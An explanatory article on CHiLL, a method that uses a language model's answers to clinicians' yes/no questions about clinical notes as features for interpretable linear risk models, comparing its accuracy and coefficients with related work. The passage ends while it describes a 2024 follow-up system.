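# Byron Wallace on interpretable features extracted from clinical notes by language models

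## Why clinicians prefer simple risk models, and the argument behind CHiLL

CHiLL ("Crafting High-Level Latents") is a method for predicting a patient's outcome from clinical notes. Denis Jered McInerney and Byron Wallace of Northeastern University, Geoffrey Young of Brigham and Women's Hospital, and Jan-Willem van de Meent of the University of Amsterdam describe it in *CHiLL* (2023). A clinician writes yes/no questions about a patient, a large language model answers them from the notes, and a small linear model turns the answers into a prediction that the clinician can break down answer by answer.

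### Health records and risk models

A patient's electronic health record stores some information in fixed fields, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals assign largely for billing. The rest is free text written by staff, such as admission notes, progress notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) write in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* that this text can describe how symptoms are developing, what the clinician makes of them and the patient's social situation, which the fields often miss. Much of the text goes unused, which McInerney, in *Research Statement*, blames on record systems that collect information far better than they display it.

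A risk model takes some of this information and returns the probability of a particular event, such as the patient dying during the stay or returning to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Those clinicians use at the bedside tend to be very simple. K and colleagues name the Framingham score for heart disease and the APACHE and SOFA scores for death in intensive care. They grant that modern deep learning is more accurate, but say the older scores are still used because anyone can see which factors went into them.

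New scores of this kind still appear. *PAD Score*, from 2026, presents one for a dangerous clotting disorder that can follow when the placenta detaches before birth. Its developers had data on 237 patients, 54 of whom developed the disorder. They chose a simple statistical model partly because they wanted a transparent points score that staff could add up in an emergency without a computer, and partly because a more complex model would probably have overfitted so little data.

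The simple statistical model in question is logistic regression. It describes each patient by a list of numbers called features, f₁ to f_N. A feature might be 1 if the patient has heart failure and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, its coefficient, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

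Training means choosing the weights, or coefficients, that best fit data from past patients. Suppose an invented readmission model has b = −2, a coefficient of 0.8 for heart failure and one of 0.5 for kidney disease. A patient with neither condition has z = −2, or a 12% risk. A patient with both has z = −0.7, or a 33% risk. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, heart failure multiplies the odds of readmission in this model by 2.2, regardless of the patient's other conditions. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that a coefficient that makes no medical sense can also alert researchers to a bias or an error in the data.

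Researchers usually grade these models by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can have a high AUROC even if all its probabilities are too high.

### Three ways to get features out of text

None of this arithmetic is hard. The trouble starts when the information is in free text and somebody has to turn it into features.

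A person can extract features by reading each patient's notes and recording whether, say, the heart is enlarged. Any clinician can understand these features, but every new feature and every new batch of patients takes hours of skilled labour. The features that matter most to clinicians are often the most laborious to extract, since the notes may never state them outright and the reader has to infer them.

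Counting words takes much less work. A bag-of-words model ignores word order and has one feature for each word in its vocabulary. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, gives more importance to words that are rare across the collection. A linear model then learns a coefficient for each word. The version that McInerney and colleagues used for comparison had a vocabulary of 30,000 words, and they place such models between small readable models and neural networks. A person can look up the coefficient for any word, but nobody can take in all 30,000, and the word "effusion" adds the same amount to the total in "large effusion" as in "no effusion".

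The third option is a neural encoder such as BERT, a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, called a dense representation. The last step is again logistic regression, now with 768 coefficients. These can be printed out, but they are useless to a reader because the inputs have no names. Each input is a by-product of training, and no one can tell which facts about the patient went into it. Wallace said of a later project, in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*: "The model, in some sense, understands what those numbers mean, but we don't."

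A linear model isn't necessarily readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes this point and distinguishes several things people mean by a transparent model. One is that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which rules out any linear model with enough features, including bag-of-words models. Another is that every input and weight has an intuitive meaning, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, such as those to the linear layer on top of BERT. Lipton also warns that, even in a small model with sensible features, each coefficient depends on which other features are included. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

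### Readable models and explained models

Another way to deal with an opaque model is to keep it and explain its predictions afterwards. This post-hoc explanation might be a second, simpler model that imitates the first, or a heat map over the words of a note. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose computation people can read without a separate explanation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument against post-hoc explanation. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be a readable model that could replace it. An explanation that can't replace the black box must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts the black box's outputs well may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary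 program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a program that used only those two features could have produced the same pattern.

The relevant property is faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though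 every explanation would be false. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who assumes that it shows how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be verified by the same tests as any post-hoc method. They also expect that most systems can't achieve perfect faithfulness, and they prefer to measure it by degrees.

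Their cautionary example is attention, the part of a neural network that weights the words of a text when combining them. Researchers had often displayed these weights to show which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights frequently did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each text separately without showing that any trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce such weights, they still found alternatives on some tasks, though less extreme ones.

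The next year the two sides wrote a paper together, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020). They built a system in which one component extracts a snippet of the text and a separate classifier receives only that snippet, so nothing outside it can influence the prediction. They admitted that they still could not say why the system picked a given snippet or what the classifier did with it.

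Similarly, CHiLL's final predictor receives only the output of an earlier component, though this output is a set of answers instead of a snippet. Because the predictor is linear, a reader can also follow how it uses the answers, but not how the language model arrives at them.

The contrast between building a readable model and explaining a black box afterwards comes from reading CHiLL beside Wallace's earlier work, not from the CHiLL paper itself. McInerney and colleagues compare CHiLL with opaque dense representations and with word counts, but they don't discuss post-hoc explanation or cite Rudin or the attention papers. The contrast does fit a lasting concern of Wallace's. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, Wallace warns of the risks of black-box models in medicine and says it is unclear how far the newer techniques for looking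 inside them offer insights that people can act on.

### The four premises

In what follows, a query is one of the clinician's yes/no questions, put to the language model together with the notes, and an inferred feature is the value that the answer gives for one patient. The case for CHiLL then needs four things to be true:

1. Clinical predictions should be open to inspection.
2. A small linear model over high-level features is open to inspection, and accurate enough.
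3. A language model can fill in those features without labelled examples.
4. Each feature measures what its query asks.

Clinicians and patients do not all demand models they can inspect. In the 2026 user study *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important both before and after seeing some. But in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not mind how an algorithm reached its decision as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One of them, citing overload, wanted "to know less". Findings on patients are also mixed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%), and a British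 study in which 86–92% of participants chose accuracy over explainability in healthcare when forced to pick one.

"As long as accuracy is guaranteed" is a large condition, however, as a case that Lipton recounts shows. A model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Measuring accuracy on past patients could not have exposed the problem. In a logistic regression, the team could see a negative weight on asthma and change it. Their neural network was more accurate, but they decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would find. This is a better argument for inspection than any survey, since it doesn't depend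 on what clinicians say they want.

Whether a small linear model is accurate enough depends on its features. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for structured data with meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reworking the data improved performance significantly. Clinical notes don't come with meaningful features. The idea behind CHiLL is roughly that a language model could supply them, in which case Rudin's argument might also apply to text.

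Some evidence suggests that more complex models predict better. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies of patients with acute coronary syndromes, in which machine learning reached 0.88 for predicting death and traditional risk scores reached 0.82, on a measure equivalent to AUROC for yes/no outcomes. McInerney lists weaker performance among the drawbacks of linear models, and CHiLL's models performed worse than both BERT and the large word-count model.

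The gap may be narrower for other designs. K and colleagues built a model that scores each section of an admission note separately and averages the scores, so a clinician can see how much each section contributed. With the largest language model they tried, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 for the same language model without that restriction. However, a clinician still can't see how the model arrives at each section's score.

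"Open to inspection" also needs qualifying, because CHiLL's models have between 10 and 105 features. Rudin cites the old rule that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, so nobody will hold a 105-feature model in mind as a whole. But a clinician can look up any single weight, or the few that affected a particular prediction most.

The new part in 2023 was using a language model to fill in the features. Hand-labelling had been the bottleneck, and in 2022 Monica Agrawal and colleagues had shown that large language models could extract structured information from clinical text without being trained for the task. McInerney and colleagues also let clinicians define each feature by writing a question.

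The remaining premise is that each feature measures what its query asks, which is a second sense of "faithful". An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its output, and a linear model does well by that standard because its coefficients are the computation. For a feature, being faithful means that the number labelled "enlarged heart" tracks enlarged hearts. McInerney and colleagues raise doubts about this themselves, and reading the coefficients can't settle them. If the language model's answers actually track how sick the patient sounds, the coefficient will still accurately show how much weight the linear model gives to the feature called "enlarged heart".

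## How CHiLL works and how well it predicts

### From a question to a risk

Each feature in CHiLL is defined by a question in ordinary English. McInerney and colleagues insert the question and the patient's notes into a fixed template and give the resulting prompt to a language model. For a diagnosis, the question is "Does this mean the patient has" followed by the diagnosis's full name. The model is used zero-shot, meaning it gets no labelled examples and no training for the task.

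The language model was Flan-T5-XXL, which Google had released openly in 2022. It ran on a single graphics card with 46 GB of memory. McInerney and colleagues wanted to avoid commercial models that run on a company's servers, partly because patient records are sensitive and partly because outsiders can't examine how a closed model works. Outsiders still can't, but the privacy problem has become easier to manage. K and colleagues, for example, used Google's Gemini through a service that complies with the data agreement for MIMIC, the collection of hospital records that both groups used.

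A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. CHiLL doesn't need the model to write anything. It takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and ignores the rest:

f = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This continuous feature lies between 0 and 1. A binary version, which is 1 if "yes" is the most probable token and 0 otherwise, gave worse predictions on every task.

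Notes are often too long for one prompt, so McInerney and colleagues split them into chunks of up to 512 tokens, used at most four chunks, and kept the highest value:

f_n = the maximum, over chunks c, of P_c(yes) / (P_c(yes) + P_c(no))

This suits a diagnosis that the notes mention only once, but a later chunk can never lower the value. If one chunk reports fluid around the lung and the next reports that it has cleared, the feature stays high.

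The final step is an ordinary logistic regression on these features, which turns their weighted total, z, into a probability.

Here is an invented example. Asked whether a patient has heart failure, the language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over irrelevant tokens. The feature is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Suppose its weight is 1.2, a second feature has a value of 0.10 and a weight of −0.8, and the constant is −1.0. Then:

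z = −1.0 + (1.2 × 0.75) + (−0.8 × 0.10) = −0.18

probability = 1 / (1 + e^0.18) ≈ 0.46

A clinician can see that the heart failure answer added 0.90 to the total and the other answer subtracted 0.08. If the language model had been certain of heart failure, the risk would have been 0.53.

### The four tasks

Three of the tasks use MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records. One is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Another uses notes from the first 48 hours to predict whether the patient will die during the stay. The third, phenotyping, has 28 yes/no labels, most of them for groups of diseases such as septicaemia or chronic kidney disease.

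For these tasks, McInerney and colleagues wrote one query for each of the ten most common ICD codes in the training data. Using more codes barely helped in early experiments. They added two custom queries about whether the patient has a chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening. They concede that the set-up is somewhat artificial, since anyone with the database could use the codes directly. But the codes can serve as reference features. Researchers can fit the same linear model to the real codes and to the language model's guesses, then compare the results to see how much predictive performance is lost by using the guesses.

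The fourth task uses the text of chest X-ray reports, without the images. A radiologist co-author wrote the questions they would ask to sort reports into categories such as pneumonia, fracture and enlarged heart. The resulting 105 features range from broad ("Does this patient have clear lungs?") to specialized ("Does this patient have Kerley B lines?").

This should be the best test of the idea, because it is the only task on which a clinician's own questions make up the whole feature set. But its labels come from CheXpert, a program that generates them from the same reports the models are given. Every model is therefore predicting the program's output from the same text, and a word-count model only has to find the words that the program looks for. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that the task has no practical use in itself. They left pleural effusion and consolidation out of the results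 because the radiologist had asked about both directly.

### Results from 2023

The table gives each model's AUROC. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.02 for readmission and about ±0.03 for most other figures.

| Model | Readmission | Mortality | Phenotyping | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiLL, continuous features with custom queries | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.719 | 0.889 |
| CHiLL, ten ICD queries only | 0.614 | 0.752 | 0.705 | – |
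| Reference ICD codes | 0.645 | 0.697 | 0.798 | – |
| TF-IDF, 100 words | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.881 |
| TF-IDF, 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.830 | 0.952 |
| BERT | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Direct zero-shot prediction | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.711 | 0.800 |

CHiLL did worse than BERT and the large word-count model on all four tasks. It scored 0.068 below the better of the two on both readmission and mortality, and 0.111 below on phenotyping. McInerney and colleagues expected this, given how few features their models have. When the word-count model was limited to 100 words, CHiLL scored higher on every task, but by at most 0.022, which is within the margin of error. That is still respectable on the MIMIC-III tasks, where CHiLL used only 12 features. On the X-ray task, CHiLL used 105 questions from a radiologist and did about as well as the 100-word model, though the origin of the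 labels favors the word-count model.

Direct zero-shot prediction prompts Flan-T5 for the outcome itself, without fitting a model to its answers. It did about as well as CHiLL on mortality and phenotyping, but clearly worse on readmission and X-rays. On the X-ray label "no finding" it scored 0.230, so it mostly ranked normal reports below abnormal ones. A linear model can correct this kind of error by giving the reversed answer a negative weight.

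The X-ray averages in the table may be slightly too high, perhaps because they still include the two labels that the researchers meant to drop. The paper's separate scores for the 12 labels average 0.877 for CHiLL and 0.775 for direct prediction.

### Are the inferred features as good as the real ones?

*CHiLL* states in its abstract that linear models with inferred features are "comparably performant" to models with reference features. Support for this claim varies widely across the three tasks that have reference codes.

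The claim roughly holds for readmission, where CHiLL scored 0.626 and the codes scored 0.645, with overlapping intervals. But CHiLL had two extra features. With the ten ICD queries alone, it scored 0.614, and its interval barely overlaps with that of the codes.

CHiLL predicted mortality much better than the billing codes did, scoring 0.806 against 0.697. About half of that lead came from two custom queries, one of them about whether the condition is life-threatening. Without those queries, CHiLL scored 0.752, which is the like-for-like comparison. It's odd that guesses at billing codes predict death better than the codes themselves, and the reason depends on what the guesses measure.

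Phenotyping is the clear exception, with CHiLL scoring 0.719 and the reference features 0.798. McInerney and colleagues point out that the phenotype labels were themselves derived from ICD codes, so the reference features partly contain the answer. Their scores for individual labels support this. The codes score above 0.9 on ten of the 28 labels, including a perfect 1.000 for disorders of lipid metabolism. On those ten, the codes average 0.964 and CHiLL 0.759. On the other 18, the codes average 0.705 and CHiLL 0.697, or 0.679 without the custom queries. Splitting the labels by the codes' scores favors CHiLL somewhat on those 18, but nearly all of the overall gap comes from the ten labels that the codes predict best.

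But that doesn't fully explain CHiLL's lower scores, because inferred features that matched the codes would have had the same advantage. For essential hypertension, the codes scored 0.996 and CHiLL 0.634, so the language model's answers lacked much of the information in the codes.

A bigger problem is that ten common billing codes are a weak baseline. A model using them scored 0.645 on readmission and 0.697 on mortality, while one using word counts from the notes scored 0.694 and 0.872. Matching the codes shows that a language model can substitute for this set of features, but not that the resulting model is accurate enough to use.

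When training data were scarce, CHiLL's small models were competitive with BERT and sometimes better. McInerney and colleagues trained each model on increasing shares of the available data. CHiLL's performance levelled off early, while BERT gained more as the data grew. This matters for hospitals that want to predict something rare or local, since they may never have enough cases to train a large model.

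### What readability costs now

Flan-T5-XXL is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so the gaps in the table are a record of 2023. More recent evidence on the price of readability comes from CALM, K and colleagues' model that scores each part of a patient's text separately and averages the scores:

z = b + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

Here s_i is the score that a fine-tuned language model gives to part i. K and colleagues tried this on the sections of MIMIC-III admission notes, and also on a language model's answers to 50 questions about each note. The patients and the outcome, death in hospital, were the same in both versions, so the four results below can be compared directly. All four use Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

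| Input | Unrestricted model, AUROC | CALM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the admission note | 0.874 | 0.862 |
| Answers to 50 questions | 0.857 | 0.842 |

Replacing the notes with answers reduced predictive performance by 0.017, and scoring the answers separately reduced it by another 0.015. The total loss was 0.032 for a model somewhat like CHiLL, in which each contribution to the prediction comes from a particular question.

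The loss looks larger on another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare. About 10% of the test patients died, so guessing would score roughly 0.10. The unrestricted model scored 0.532 on the notes, while CALM scored 0.496 on the notes and 0.451 on the answers. K and colleagues raised CALM's score on the notes to 0.517 by training it to imitate the unrestricted model.

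CALM is also harder to interpret than CHiLL because a language model produces each score. K and colleagues found that the model gave different risk scores to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing.

BERT in the CHiLL experiments and Qwen3-8B in the CALM experiments coincidentally had the same AUROC, 0.874, for predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-III. CHiLL used notes from the first 48 hours, whereas CALM used only the sections that staff typically write on arrival, and the two groups prepared their data differently. AUROC depends on how hard the patients are to tell apart, so figures from different datasets aren't comparable, even when the task has the same name. The matching figures therefore don't show that language models failed to improve in the two years between the experiments.

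Some developers also have a language model answer questions about notes, as CHiLL does, but don't use a readable model to make the predictions. Bernstein, Janeke and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, from the company HealthLeap and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Hospital Malnutrition Screening*. They wrote 20 multiple-choice questions based on diagnostic criteria and research, and an open language model answered them from the longest note written around admission. They combined the answers with laboratory values, diagnoses and other data in a set of boosted decision trees, a model that adds up many small trees and is too large to read. They explained its predictions with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features.

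On the first day in hospital, the system had an AUROC of 0.92 for malnutrition recorded in the discharge codes. When it flagged as many patients as the nurses' usual two-question screen, it caught 49% of these cases and the screen caught 24%. When dietitians' records were used as the standard instead, the system caught 52% and the screen caught 35%. The language model's answers alone predicted malnutrition less well than the other data alone, and combining the two worked best.

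*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) uses a similar design for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model turns the clinician's narrative into structured values, a separate check removes implausible ones, and boosted trees calculate the risk. With designs like these, a clinician can still check the extracted facts but can't follow the calculation from those facts to the risk.

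### Who should write the questions?

CHiLL relies on an expert to think of the right questions, and there is some evidence that one expert's list was incomplete. When McInerney and colleagues removed X-ray features at random, performance fell in a way that suggested more features would have improved it. While annotating 50 reports, the radiologist also noticed that many useful features were missing from the list.

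Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, argue that no list written in advance can be complete. Even smoking status has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit. Their method, BC-LLM, has a language model propose the questions and then revise them against the data:

1. The language model extracts short phrases from every note, and uses the most predictive ones to write a first small set of questions.
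2. The program drops one question and takes a random part of the data, for example half. It finds the phrases there that best predict what the remaining questions miss.
3. The language model sees those phrases, suggests replacement questions and answers them for every patient.
4. The program compares the new set of questions with the old one on the rest of the data, and decides whether to make the swap.

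In the simplest version, the chance of accepting a new question is the smaller of 1 and this ratio:

r = p(remaining outcomes | new questions) / p(remaining outcomes | old questions)

Both probabilities also depend on the outcomes in the first part of the data. The method always accepts a question that makes the remaining outcomes more likely, and accepts one that makes them half as likely half the time. It therefore tends to filter out the language model's bad suggestions. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method settles on the most predictive set of questions as the number of patients grows, even if the language model's guesses are poor.

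The researchers tried BC-LLM at a hospital that already had a model for predicting readmission in heart failure patients from laboratory and bedside measurements. With 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing, adding four questions about the notes raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64. The interval for the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the features on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, while the original model's top features and the questions from simpler language-model methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked that some questions suggested actions the hospital could take, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled. But nobody asked clinicians to write a competing set of questions.

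Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, did include clinicians' features. They predicted whether prostate cancer would return within five years in 147 patients at Stanford. All their models were logistic regressions that started from the same basic data, such as age and blood tests, and differed in what they added from the notes:

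| Features added from the notes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.691 |
| Clinicians' features, extracted by hand | 0.771 |
| Clinicians' features, extracted by a language model | 0.732 |
| Features chosen and extracted by language-model agents (SNOW) | 0.761 |

SNOW divides the work among several agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. One proposes features, another extracts them, and a third checks a sample against the notes and can send a feature back or reject it. SNOW scored 0.761, compared with 0.732 for the clinician-guided version, but the clinicians' features scored highest of all when people extracted them. The clinician-guided version seems to have scored lower because of its extraction, which had no checking loop, rather than because of the clinicians' choice of features.

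Even that reading may be too confident, because the cancer returned in only 11 of the 147 patients. Wang and colleagues split the data into three parts for testing, so each part had three or four recurrences on average, and a single badly ranked patient could shift the result noticeably. They repeated this 50 times with different splits, but every repetition relied on the same 11 recurrences.

In a revised version of the paper from December 2025, the agents' features scored 0.767 and the manual features 0.762, reversing the original order. Wang and colleagues also added 2,084 heart failure patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the hospital database. SNOW's features predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.851 and death within a year with 0.763, better than the basic data or dense representations of the notes. Manual extraction was impractical for so many patients, so the larger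 cohort doesn't show whether clinicians or agents choose better features. The original paper described SNOW as working without human intervention, but the revision reports five hours of clinician oversight, still only about 1/48 of the expert effort that manual extraction took.

Outside medicine, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 29 yes/no questions predicted brain responses to stories better than an older set of 985 interpretable features. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) found that using more questions improves performance but gives people more to check.

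A language model can also help design a readable score that staff then use without the model. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), agents build a fixed checklist in which every item counts equally. Using the checklist avoids the cost and unreliability of running a language model at the bedside. But if an item depends on a detail buried in the notes, someone has to find it.

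## What the coefficients show, and whether they help clinicians

A model can use only the answers to the questions chosen for it, and training sets the weight of each answer. A clinician can then consider whether those weights make medical sense.

### Agreement with a radiologist

The radiologist who wrote the 105 X-ray questions also marked in advance which ones should support each of the 12 labels. McInerney and colleagues then ranked the features for each label by coefficient and checked how high the marked ones ranked.

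For five of the 12 labels, the top feature was one the radiologist had marked, a precision at 1 of 0.42. A random order would put a marked feature first for about one label, assuming that the marks match the paper's appendix, which groups the questions by the label they may support. The AUC, here the chance that a marked feature ranks above an unmarked one, averaged 0.67 across the labels. The weights therefore agree with the radiologist better than chance, but not closely.

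Some of the individual scores depend on very few features. The perfect 1.00 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it) comes from a single marked question. The worst score, 0.29 for lung opacity, apparently comes from two questions, about blood and fluid in the air sacs, neither of which reached the top 20. Support devices scored only 0.49 despite having 24 questions about devices such as stents, tubes and pacemakers, which may be partly because of how the features were marked. The appendix puts gastric and nasogastric tubes under "other features", so a model that sensibly used them to predict a support device could have lost credit. McInerney and colleagues say the marks may not be exhaustive.

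A bigger weakness is that one co-author, a radiologist, wrote the questions, marked which features should support a label, and judged the finished coefficients. A second radiologist might have marked different features. The marks also don't cover features that should count against a label, so this test can't show whether the negative weights make sense. To check those, the radiologist reviewed 15 top features for atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, and found that most of the weights, both positive and negative, matched expectations. But the radiologist could already see the weights, which makes it easier to find reasons for them.

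### How the weight is spread

McInerney and colleagues also argue that CHiLL's models are easier to read because a few features have most of the weight, while a large word-count model spreads it over thousands of words. They measured the spread with entropy. Ignoring the signs, they turned the N coefficients into shares that add up to 1:

p_i = e^|w_i| / (e^|w₁| + … + e^|w_N|)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_N ln p_N)

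H is close to 0 if one feature has nearly all the weight, and reaches its maximum, ln N, if all the shares are equal.

| Model | Readmission | Mortality | Phenotyping | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiLL, continuous features with custom queries | 2.51 | 1.13 | 1.75 | 3.08 |
| TF-IDF, 100 words | 4.54 | 2.67 | 3.84 | 1.79 |
| TF-IDF, 30,000 words | 10.30 | 10.27 | 9.50 | 4.17 |

The 30,000-word model has the highest entropy on every task, but McInerney and colleagues concede that this is probably because it has many more features. The maximum entropy is 10.3 for 30,000 words and about 2.6 for CHiLL's 12 features and the constant. On readmission both models are close to their maximum, so by this measure CHiLL spreads its weight almost as evenly as the word-count model.

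The measure also gives a share to words that the model ignores, because e^0 is 1. Suppose a model gave ten words a weight of 5 and the other 29,990 a weight of 0. Anyone could read that model in a minute, but its entropy would be about 10.1.

On X-rays, the 100-word model concentrated its weight more than CHiLL did and predicted the labels about as well. So if CHiLL's model is easier to read there, it must be because its features mean more to a radiologist than single words do.

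### Three odd cases

The most informative coefficients are the surprising ones, and McInerney and colleagues describe three cases in some detail.

The first concerns apical lucency, a dark area at the top of the lung on an X-ray. It suggests a pneumothorax, meaning air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make part of the lung collapse. It should therefore count as evidence for atelectasis, but the model counted it as evidence against. McInerney and colleagues suspect that because a pneumothorax is so serious, a radiologist who finds one may not look for atelectasis or mention it. If so, the model learned a reporting habit that misrepresents how the two conditions are related. This is speculation, but counting how often reports of a pneumothorax also mention atelectasis would be a first check.

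In another case, the model predicted edema (fluid in the lungs) for a report that CheXpert, the labelling program, had marked as negative. The radiologist looked at the features that had contributed most to the prediction. Two of them, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", described the report accurately. They could support edema, but they more often point to pneumonia or something else. The radiologist then read the report and decided that the model was right.

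This example is weaker evidence for readable models than it first seems. McInerney and colleagues picked it because edema already looked plausible on a quick reading, and the report settled the question. A black-box model that disagreed with the label could also have led the radiologist to check the report. The features did make it quicker to see what the prediction was based on.

The third case is the best argument for examining how each feature contributes to a prediction. The linear model correctly predicted pneumonia, and the language model had correctly given a high value to consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. But the coefficient for consolidation was negative, and the prediction was right because other features outweighed it. A team that checked only the predictions would have missed this error, which the breakdown shows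 is in the linear model and not in the language model's answer.

Even so, a negative coefficient doesn't necessarily mean the model treats consolidation as reassuring. Other questions cover lobar, segmental and hazy opacities, which overlap with consolidation. If two features nearly always occur together, the data mostly determine the sum of their weights. Weights of 2.0 and −0.5 then give almost the same predictions as 0.8 and 0.7. Lipton's warning about vaccination and flu risk applies here, since the sign can depend on which other features are in the model.

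### Should a team remove a feature that looks wrong?

McInerney and colleagues leave open why a weight might conflict with an expert's judgment, but they suggest three possible reasons. The language model may have answered the question behind that feature badly, the data may contain a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere, or, less likely in their view, the expert may be wrong. They also ask whether removing such a feature would help predictions generalize to new patients.

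The right response to an unexpected coefficient depends on the reason for it, which a team can't tell from the coefficient alone. For readmission, McInerney and colleagues could compare the inferred features with real billing codes. Coronary atherosclerosis ranked near the top only in the inferred version, so they suspected the language model's answers. A hospital that writes new questions has no such codes. If the problem is overlap between features, deleting one without adjusting the other weights could make the predictions worse, so the team would at least have to retrain the model.

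Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, tried something close to pruning. The group had earlier built BC-LLM and now added clinicians, who reviewed the questions and weights after each round of training. One of its models used five yes/no questions to predict which children had a brain injury after a blow to the head. In the second round, a normal score on a standard test of consciousness raised the predicted risk. The team then accepted a question only if its coefficient had the sign a language model predicted on medical grounds, and the AUROC stayed at 0.90.

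Giving the coefficients sensible signs didn't hurt performance in that dataset, but it didn't make the model generalize either. When the team split the results by hospital site, the corrected model scored 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other. Loss of consciousness, its strongest feature, predicted injury well only at the first campus, which had supplied three-quarters of the patients. Giving the two campuses equal weight in training raised the lower score to 0.80 without changing the higher one.

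The reviews were more useful for finding faults in the data. The first round's model used five questions and looked excellent, with an AUROC of 0.92. One question was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan. Many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already made. Another question was whether the note mentioned the consciousness test at all, which depends more on how staff write notes than on the child. The team removed the patients with earlier scan results and reworded the instructions.

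### From numbers to snippets of text

Finding faults during development is one use of a readable model. Helping a clinician with a particular patient is another, and McInerney and Wallace turned to it the following year. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, replaced CHiLL's numbers with short pieces of text that a clinician can read. Their system estimates the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema in intensive-care patients:

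1. Flan-T5-XXL reads each past report and answers whether it contains evidence of one of these diagnoses, or of a risk factor on a clinician's list. If the answer is yes, a second prompt asks it to write out the evidence as a snippet.
2. A version of BERT trained on clinical text converts each snippet e_j into a list of numbers, f(e_j). Multiplying these by the learned weights for diagnosis i gives the snippet's score.
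3. The system averages the scores, adds a constant for the diagnosis, and converts the total, z_i, into a probability as logistic regression does.

s_ij = w_i · f(e_j)

z_i = b_i + (s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_iE) / E

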